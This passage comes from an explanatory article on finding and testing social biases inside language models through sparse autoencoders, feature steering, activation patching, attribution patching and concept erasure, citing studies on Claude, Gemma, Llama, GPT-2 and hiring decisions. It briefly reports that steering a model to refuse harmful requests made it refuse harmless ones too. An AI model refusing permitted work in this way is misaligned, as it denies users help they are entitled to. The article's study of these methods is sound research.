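Suppose "green" scores 3 in both runs, while "purple" scores 2.5 with the saved state and 1 with the plain word. The model would answer "green". With k = 1, the new scores are 6 − 3 = 3 for "green" and 5 − 1 = 4 for "purple", so the answer changes to "purple", which is correct. The method improved on existing ones by up to 33% in relative terms. Setting k too high could presumably cause the opposite error, making ordinary broccoli look unusual.

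Some related methods use a separate model to describe the audited model's hidden states, so the expectations in the description may not come from the audited model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that such methods could do well on a common test without any access to the audited model's internals. A fluent description of a hidden state may therefore consist of what the explaining model learned in training or could infer from the text. Before relying on a description, an auditor can ask the explaining model the same question without giving it the hidden state. If it still answers "she" for the nurse, its original answer is no evidence of a stereotype in the audited model.

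## Can sparse autoencoders reveal biases the auditor did not think to test for?

An association test needs word lists and a probe needs labels, so with either method the auditor has to name a bias before looking for it. A sparse autoencoder breaks hidden states down into a large set of features without word lists or labels, and the auditor then looks at what each feature responds to. In principle, one of these features could represent a stereotype that nobody had thought of.

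### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than a hidden state has entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the vector space, and the directions overlap slightly. Each piece of text involves only a few of them, so it should be possible to work out which few directions add up to a given hidden state.

A sparse autoencoder learns to do this from a large collection of hidden states. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a design with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, calculates how active each feature i is for a hidden state x:

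f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a list of weights and b_i is a constant. If the sum is negative, the activation is 0 and the feature is off. The second layer, the decoder, has a direction d_i for each feature. It rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions of the active features and a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

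loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

where ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes the network to use few features, and λ sets its weight. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K most active features, as Peng, Movva and colleagues explain in *Position* (2025).

Suppose hidden states have two entries and the dictionary has three features: nursing (1, 0), women (0, 1) and sport (−1, 0). For simplicity, let the encoder weights equal the directions and the constants be 0. A sentence about a female nurse has the hidden state (3, 4). The activations are 3 for nursing, 4 for women and 0 for sport, so the reconstruction is (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.

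A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) would lower the loss to 0.5. Its activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the reconstruction is still exact. If every nurse in the training text is a woman, training therefore favors one "female nurse" feature over two separate ones. A male nurse at (3, 0) would reveal the merged feature, which reconstructs him as (1.08, 1.44), with a squared error of 5.76. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, training on reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

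Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. An auditor who looks only at the features can't see whatever is in the remaining variance. Many features were also useless. In the largest dictionary, 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

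### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and usually ask a language model what these texts have in common that other texts lack. They can then check the description by having a model use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

A feature's description depends on the texts used to write it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used hospital discharge summaries to study features of Google's Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In the hospital notes, it responded to replacements of heart valves and tubes. Another, labelled as being about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass" and was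 related to blood flow. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a Llama model write new descriptions based on clinical text. An auditor who searched the original labels for medical terms would have missed both features.

A label can also fit all the available texts and still be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imagines a translation model that gives "the doctor" a masculine form in Spanish, and a unit inside it that causes this. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The unit could therefore represent "doctor", which would mean the model infers gender from the profession, or "male", which would mean the unit only expresses gender and isn't evidence of bias. An auditor needs sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs to tell which it is.

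### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found many features related to racism, sexism, hatred and slurs. The existence of these features isn't alarming in itself, since, as the researchers note, knowing about lies is different from lying.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tests what some of Claude's features do by steering, which means setting a feature's activation artificially high or low while the model runs. Setting a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its highest normal value made Claude alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The paper stresses that this doesn't show what the model would write in normal use.

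Another feature, "gender bias awareness", responded to discussions of gender imbalance in professions, such as a remark that female nurses far outnumber male ones. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows how steering this feature changed Claude's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude gave six completions, and the nurse was "he" in one of them. With a steering factor of 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been dominated by women. With a factor of 12, it began to write about primary school teachers.

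Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested feature steering systematically, varying the steering factor from −20 to 20 for 29 features related to social bias and politics. The researchers measured nine kinds of social bias with the BBQ benchmark, and political leanings with questions about abortion and immigration. They also used two tests of general and medical knowledge to check whether steering damaged the model.

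Between −5 and 5, the model's knowledge scores held up reasonably well for all 29 features, but they fell sharply outside that range. The table gives some of the effects within that range.

| Feature | Steering factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple perspectives | 0 to 5 | Overall bias score down about 3%; age bias down 17%, disability bias down 7% |
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender bias up 10%, age bias up 13% |
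| Opposition to abortion | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers up 50%, anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigration | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% |

The "multiple perspectives" feature and another for neutrality reduced bias scores in all nine categories, though the neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy. But turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature made the answers more biased, perhaps because it drew the model's attention to gender where gender was irrelevant. This feature affected age bias even more, although it doesn't necessarily respond to texts about age. The abortion feature had a much larger effect on answers about immigration than the immigration feature did. The texts that activate a feature are therefore a poor guide to the effect of turning it up.

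Ordinary instructions had side effects too, as instructions about abortion also changed Claude's answers on immigration. Claude chose anti-abortion answers 83% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion, but only 68% of the time when told that it was strongly against abortion in all circumstances. Anthropic found neither steering nor prompting clearly better. The estimates were noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question, and they tested only 29 of the millions of features in the dictionary.

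*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace studied what a model associates with a patient's race. They took discharge summaries of patients recorded as Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. For each summary, they recorded the highest activation of each of about 16,000 features, then trained a probe to predict race from these activations, with a penalty that makes it rely on few features.

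In both Gemma models the researchers studied, with two and nine billion parameters, the feature that best predicted race responded to mentions of African American identity. On its own, it had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). More worryingly, it responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. The researchers found similar examples in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

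They then used steering to see whether the feature affected the models' judgement. Each model read 500 accounts of hospital stays, stated the patient's race and judged whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning up the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason.

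The contrast between the two features is better evidence than the size of the increase. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength with a score that rewarded "yes" answers and penalised garbled text, so the method favoured large effects. An artificially strong activation also differs from a note that mentions a patient's race.

Next, they tested whether switching the feature off would reduce bias. They asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

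| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature worked better than the instruction in all three cases. But this hardly helped when the models judged real hospital notes or decided whether a patient in a written case should get pain medication. The researchers made two versions of each case, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient. All five combinations of task and model showed a racial difference. Switching off every feature the researchers could identify as related to race (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one) changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race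 reduced the difference in four of the five combinations but overcorrected in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be mixed up with clinical concepts in realistic notes. If so, removing the information about race would also remove medical information, and an auditor would have to check whether each clinical feature is partly a proxy for race.

### Religion and violence

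In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) looked for associations between religions and violence in five models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama families. They wrote short sentences about five religions, such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church", and others with words like "terrorist" and "extremist". They used Neuronpedia to find the 20 most active features for each sentence. They then counted how many features each religion shared with the violence sentences and expressed that count as a percentage of the average for all five religions, so 100 means an average overlap.

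| Religion | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 117 | 122 | 110 | 113 | 109 |
| Christianity | 96 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 100 |
| Judaism | 96 | 94 | 106 | 94 | 100 |
| Buddhism | 96 | 94 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Hinduism | 94 | 94 | 94 | 102 | 90 |

Islam had the highest score in every model, and this consistency is more convincing than any single score because the counts are small. In Llama, for example, Islam shared 12 features with the violence sentences, while Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism shared 11 each. Much of the overlap may have nothing to do with violence, since all the sentences have the same simple form, which probably activates some of the same features.

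Simbeck and Mahran also searched the texts that most strongly activate each religion's features for 12 words related to crime. In the three Gemma models, Islam had the highest share of texts containing a crime word (3.46% in the chat version, compared with 2.44% for Christianity). Unexpectedly, Hinduism had the highest share in GPT-2 and Llama (4.44% in Llama, compared with 3.23% for Islam). The researchers suggest that this reflects training text about regions where religion is closely tied to political conflict. However, Hinduism had the lowest overlap with violence features in the same Llama model, so the two measures gave conflicting results.

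### Did anyone find a bias they weren't looking for?

All of these studies began with a chosen group or topic. Anthropic's researchers chose features whose labels concerned bias or politics. Simbeck and Mahran chose the religions, violence sentences and crime words in advance. Their result for Hinduism was surprising, but they could find it only because they had included Hinduism in their list.

Ahsan and Wallace came closer to discovery. They chose race in advance, but found the associations with cocaine and prison by reading what activated the feature. A probe trained on ordinary hidden states would have given them a direction but no readable list of associations. Still, a link between Black people and crime is one of the first stereotypes an American auditor would test for. Their most surprising result, that the smaller Gemma model was more willing to give pain medication to Black patients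 than to White ones, came from comparing outputs.

Peng and colleagues describe a clearer case of discovery, though it concerns people's choices rather than a model's hidden states. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to records of people choosing the better of two chatbot replies, the kind of data companies use to train chatbots. They looked for any feature that predicted the choice. Toxic replies won surprisingly often, while replies that emphasised environmental sustainability tended to lose. Peng and colleagues suggest that the same approach could help to show how language models stereotype different groups.

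### Plain probes and the case for discovery

When the auditor can already name a bias, simpler methods often work at least as well as sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons from 2025. In one, which covered 113 tasks such as recognising happy tweets, classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on Gemma's hidden states. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, linear probes and prompting a language model both detected concepts better than the autoencoder did, and prompting and fine-tuning steered models better. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

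Detection is weaker because the autoencoder's reconstruction is an imperfect copy of the hidden state, so a classifier that uses it has less information.

A technique called SHIFT appears to remove gender bias from a classifier trained on biased data to predict people's occupations. It does this by switching off the features related to gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too simple to show that sparse autoencoders are useful.

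Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task, because in each case the researchers knew the concept in advance. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher wants a list of candidate concepts. Mistakes also matter less in this use, because the auditor can check each candidate without relying on the feature that suggested it. For example, if a feature leads an auditor to suspect that a hiring model reacts to mentions of career breaks, the auditor can label which applications mention them and test the idea directly.

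This is a good answer to the comparisons with probes, but the follow-up test is essential. An auditor could run pairs of applications with men's and women's names through a model and list every feature whose activity differs. With a dictionary of 16,384 features and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 819 would appear on the list by chance even if the names made no difference. The auditor would need a stricter threshold and a second set of applications to tell which differences were real. The follow-up test also can't find a bias that was not on the list.

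### Features that split, go silent or never appear

A concept can have one feature in a small dictionary and many in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. A large dictionary might split a stereotype about women into a dozen narrow features, each too weak for an auditor to notice.

A feature can also be inactive where it should respond. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe an example from earlier research in which a feature for words beginning with L can fail to activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. If a model's "nurse" feature already included an association with women, a general feature for women might similarly fail to activate on "nurse". The auditor would then see no link between nurses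 and women, because the association was strong enough to be built into the "nurse" feature.

Paulo and Belrose studied how much a dictionary depends on chance. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data, changing only the random seed. They then matched each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart's. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large.

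Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to single letters inside longer words. Even with nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. An auditor could therefore find a stereotype in one dictionary and miss it in another, even though the model was the same. Training several dictionaries would help but would take more computation.

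Agreement between dictionaries also depends on their design. Those trained with a sparsity penalty, like Anthropic's, agreed more than those that keep only the K most active features. Longer training also increased the overlap, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary can work well without having reproducible features.

The text used to train the autoencoder also matters. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that was identified in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Anthropic's dictionaries had the opposite gap because their training text contained no conversations in the format Claude's users see.

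Even a very large dictionary leaves concepts out. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million features. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it appeared in text. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. Anthropic said at the time that finding a full set of features with its methods would take far more computing power than training the model had. Stereotypes about small ethnic or religious groups rarely appear in the training text, so they are among the least likely to get their own features. A model can still represent such a group by combining broader features, such as one for a region and one for a faith, but an auditor reading the labels one at a time would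 miss the combination.

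## Does the model use the stereotypes it encodes?

A probe can show that the hidden state at "nurse" encodes an association with women, but the model may never use that information when it generates text. To test this, researchers change something inside the model while it runs and check whether the output changes. A change in output is stronger evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, although researchers can still attribute the effect to the wrong part of the model or the wrong concept.

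### Tracing gender through GPT-2

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed a statistical method for working out how a treatment has its effect. For example, a drug might help patients directly but also give them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches might affect their recovery too. The drug's indirect effect is the part that passes through the aspirin, and its direct effect is the rest.

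In the GPT-2 study, the treatment is a change to the text and the outcome is a measure of gender bias. The mediator is a neuron or an attention head, which may carry part of the treatment's effect on the outcome. Each layer has several attention heads, which set how much weight each earlier word gets when the model processes a word.

The outcome, y, is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in y:

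total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

For a mediator z, such as one neuron, there are two further calculations:

direct effect = y(man, with z as it was for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with z as it was for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

Suppose GPT-2 reads "nurse", but the researcher sets one neuron to the value it had when the model read "man". If y rises from 0.14 to 0.21, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.5.

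Vig and colleagues averaged these effects over 2,873 sentences about 169 occupations. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as changing all of them. Most of these neurons were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it.

The attention experiment used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of "was caring", which suits the nurse, and "was screaming", which suits the farmer, before and after changing "she" to "he". Ten of the model's 144 attention heads accounted for the full effect of all 144, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. One of the most influential heads linked the pronoun to the person whose stereotyped gender matched it, and another linked it to the other person. The total effect of changing the pronoun in one set of these sentences rose from 0.25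 in the small model to 1.05 in the largest.

The neuron experiment doesn't isolate a stereotype, because it replaces a word that only suggests a gender with one that states it. A model with no stereotype about nurses would give "he" and "she" the same probability after "nurse", so its y would be 1. After "man" it should still prefer "he", and if y were again 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1. The neurons that carry this effect may only be detecting the word "man", which would fit their position in the earliest layers. The attention experiment is better evidence because neither pronoun determines who was caring or screaming. A model with no stereotypes about nurses and farmers should therefore continue the sentence in the same way after both pronouns, for a total effect of 0.

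The result also depends on how researchers define the mediator. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a photo shows a female nurse, and reduced each hidden state to one number. When that number measured the state along a chosen direction, the share of the effect that passed through it at layer 31 ranged from 58.4% to 96.3% across three ways of choosing the direction. When the number was the hidden state's length as a vector or the average of its entries, the effect was almost zero, because these numbers discard most of the information about gender.

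### Copying a state from one run to another

Measuring an indirect effect is a form of activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general procedure. For a stereotype about nurses, it could go like this:

1. Run the model on "The surgeon said that" and save the hidden state at "surgeon" in one layer.
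2. Run it on "The nurse said that", but replace the hidden state at "nurse" in that layer with the saved one.
3. Measure M, the model's score for "he" minus its score for "she".
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

A common way to report the result is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers:

recovered share = (M patched − M nurse) / (M surgeon − M nurse)

If M is −2 for the nurse, 1 for the surgeon and −0.5 with the patch, the patch recovers 1.5 / 3 = 50% of the difference.

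Patching can only find parts of the model that handle a difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while replacing it with its Italian translation finds where the model handles the language. An auditor who replaces "nurse" with "man" will find parts that handle stated gender, as Vig and colleagues may have done. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and altered prompt can lead to different interpretations.

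An experiment can miss a component that matters if another component does the same job. Suppose two attention heads each supply enough information about nurses to produce "she". Replacing either head's output with its output for a neutral word changes nothing, because the other head still works, so the auditor may conclude that neither matters. The reverse experiment starts from the neutral word and copies in one head's "nurse" output at a time. It would find both heads, because either output is enough to produce "she". If the model needs both heads, only the first experiment finds them. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) extends mediation analysis to sets of components, which can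 reveal effects that patching one component at a time would miss.

A large effect from patching a single direction within a hidden state, instead of the whole state, can also mislead researchers, who often treat it as a sign that they have found the concept. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows why. Suppose the output is 3a − 2b, where a and b are the two entries of a hidden state, and both are 0 in one run and 1 in another. Copying the whole state from the second run into the first raises the output by 1, but copying only a raises it by 3. The effect of copying only a is larger because it leaves out b, which would have lowered the output by 2, not because a represents the concept more cleanly.

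Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains a direction so that patching it from one run into another makes the second run produce the first run's answer. On one benchmark, its score was typically two to three times that of patching the whole state. The usual training goal keeps rewarding larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect the network itself produces. An auditor who has trained a "gender direction" with the usual goal should report both its effect and the effect of patching the whole state.

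### The gradient shortcut

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a model with thousands of attention heads and many more neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a component's activation is a in one run and a + δ in the other, then

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient of the output score M, as in TCAV. Covering every component takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

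The estimate assumes that M changes in a straight line. If M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = 2, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The estimate can also miss a component almost entirely. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to "nurse", a tiny change hardly affects that weight, so the gradient is close to 0, even though copying in a different state might move the weight to another word. *AtP* (2024) reports many false negatives of this kind and reduces them by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak relationship between the estimates and the true effects (R² = 0.27), although the method found relevant components well.

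Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

H contains the second derivatives of M, which describe how the gradient changes. For M(a) = a², H is 2 and the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, the missing amount. Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components that mattered most, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 20% on a task about keeping track of names and 53% on factual recall. The correction reduced these errors to 8% and 51%. On one task with a small Pythia model, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting the change into five steps solved this.

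None of these tasks concerned stereotypes, but the errors are large enough to matter in a bias audit. Attribution patching ranked one GPT-2 attention head 27th in importance, when its true rank was seventh. An auditor can use attribution patching to draw up a long list of candidate components, but should check the important ones with activation patching before reporting them.

### Erasing a concept to see if the model misses it

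An auditor can also remove information from a model's hidden states. If removing gender information stops the model from preferring "she" for nurses, the model was probably using that information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed this test. It relies on concept erasure, which changes representations so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer predict an attribute from them.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then removes the direction of the classifier's weights, w, from every vector x, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues removed their gender direction:

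new x = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), w · x is 7 and the new vector is (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with w is 0, so this classifier can no longer use the vector to predict gender. Another classifier may still predict gender using a different direction, so INLP trains a new one on the altered vectors and repeats this until the classifiers can no longer predict gender.

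On the most strongly gendered GloVe words, 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover the gender lean 85% of the time. INLP can also remove more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

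*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. (This holds for the usual convex loss functions, such as the one used in logistic regression.) It then derives the smallest change that makes the averages equal:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part linked to the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction. Suppose men's vectors average (2, 1) and women's average (0, 1), the groups are equally large, and the two entries are uncorrelated. LEACE sets everyone's first entry to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so both groups average (1, 1).

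Two groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. If half the men have the value −1, half have 1, and all the women have 0, both groups average 0, but checking whether the value is 0 separates them perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank people by group when the averages are equal. If three men score 1, 1 and −2 and all the women score 0, both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman two times out of three.

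Gender can also remain readable within an occupation. Suppose male nurses and female engineers score 1, while female nurses and male engineers score −1. With equal numbers in each group, men and women both average 0, but a model with access to a person's occupation can infer their gender from the score. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each classifier on people from a single occupation when they applied INLP to job data.

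If erasing gender from a model's representations doesn't change its output, the model may still be using gender in a form the method didn't remove. It may also recover gender in a later layer from other words in the text, so *LEACE* introduces "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at every layer in turn.

If erasing the gender direction changes the model's output, gender may not be the reason. In a dataset where most nurses are women, the difference between the average representations of men and women includes part of the difference between nurses and everyone else, so erasing it can also damage the model's information about nursing. An auditor can check for this by testing whether the model can still distinguish occupations, and by erasing unrelated directions to see how much an edit of that size changes the output.

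### Toxic directions that survived training

A harmful representation sometimes stays in a model after the harmful behaviour has mostly gone. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this in GPT-2. The researchers used a probe for toxic comments to locate vectors that pushed the model's output towards toxic words. They then applied preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two continuations, and made the preferred continuation non-toxic in each pair.

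The model wrote much less toxic text afterwards, but the toxic vectors had barely changed. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the hidden states so that they activated those vectors less. The researchers could bring the toxicity back by making the vectors easier to activate. An auditor who looked only for toxic vectors would have missed the improvement, because both versions of the model contained them. Testing only the outputs would have shown the improvement but not how easily it could be undone.

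### Stereotypes in three multilingual models

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) applied probes, attribution patching and sparse autoencoders to the same three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The study used questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, social class and sexual orientation.

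In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the model must identify who was uncomfortable with the phone. Without further information, Llama chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish, where it correctly responded that it couldn't answer. In Dutch, Llama chose the grandfather even when the text described the grandson as struggling.

For the probes, the researchers took questions like the second version, where the text contradicts the stereotype, and added either the correct answer or the stereotyped one. They averaged the hidden states over the whole text and trained a probe at each layer to tell which answer had been added. The probes did best in the middle layers, with peak macro-averaged F1 scores of 0.845 for Llama, 0.894 for Qwen and 0.899 for Gemma. Control probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance.

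The researchers also used attribution patching to compare runs with and without the deciding sentence, and runs that pointed towards the stereotype with runs that pointed away from it. In all three models, the estimated influence on the answer was greatest at the final layer. The probes had peaked much earlier, by 36% of the model's depth in Qwen, 48% in Gemma and 53% in Llama.

This is good evidence that the layer with the best probe score is a poor guide to where an intervention will have the most effect, but weaker evidence about where a model starts to use a stereotype. After the last layer, the output depends only on the hidden state at the final position. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying that state therefore always has the full effect of changing the input, so a peak there would be unsurprising for almost any property. The probes and the patching also used different comparisons.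 In the probe data, the stereotyped answer was always wrong, so a probe that only recognised wrong answers would have scored well.

Next, the researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. The features came from four ready-made dictionaries, two trained on English text and two on multilingual text. The researchers switched off each feature in turn and measured the change in bias in English, Spanish and Dutch on SHADES, a separate set of stereotypes.

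To test whether a feature's effect was stable across languages, they divided the standard deviation of its effects by their average size. For example, if switching off a feature changes the bias score by −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 in the three languages, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. They counted an effect as stable if the ratio was below 0.5, and used the same rule for social categories.

| Dictionary | Features tested | Stable across languages | Stable across categories | Average change in bias | Tests showing a significant reduction |
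|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope (English) | 535 | 18% | 0 | −0.055 | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope (English) | 744 | 6% | 0 | −0.016 | 3.1% |
| Qwen-Multi (multilingual) | 702 | 6% | 0 | −0.0008 | 4.3% |
| Llama-Multi (multilingual) | 499 | 7% | 0 | +0.0002 | 1.8% |

No feature had a stable effect across social categories, so these experiments found no general "stereotype switch". This is partly to be expected, because the researchers chose each feature for its response to one category. Of the 139 Llama-Scope features with a published description, 123 matched the category they were chosen for.

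As in Anthropic's steering experiments, a feature's description didn't predict the effect of changing it. Switching off the disability features raised the bias score by 0.280 on average with Llama-Scope but lowered it by 0.090 with Gemma-Scope. In Llama-Scope, switching off features that were stable across languages reduced bias more than switching off the others. That pattern disappeared in both multilingual dictionaries and reversed for English and Spanish in Gemma-Scope.

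The effects were also small. With a two-sided test at the 5% threshold, about 2.5% of tests would show a significant reduction by chance, and only Llama-Scope's rate is far above that. The multilingual dictionaries may have been a poor test, because they are hardly sparse. On average, about 10,800 of Llama-Multi's 32,768 features were active at once, and about 26,900 of Qwen-Multi's. Switching off one feature among so many would probably do little even if the model relied heavily on stereotypes.

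### Hiring decisions in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested an intervention on models' hiring decisions. They gave models real IT résumés and asked whether to interview the candidate. The versions of each résumé differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

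With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and text about its culture from its careers page. Some prompts told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no about jobs at Meta.

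The gaps remained about as large when the researchers removed the passages praising diversity from Meta's careers page, and gaps also appeared with text from the software company Palantir, so those passages do not seem to explain the direction of the bias. That direction is the opposite of the one in Bai and colleagues' decision tests, where models mostly decided against the marginalised group. A model can therefore use race in a decision without following the stereotype that an auditor expects.

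Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also required them to be highly selective. None of the explanations the researchers checked in the biased conditions mentioned race or gender. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's name and pronouns changed. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government IT skills were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumé was identical, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

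### Editing race and gender step by step

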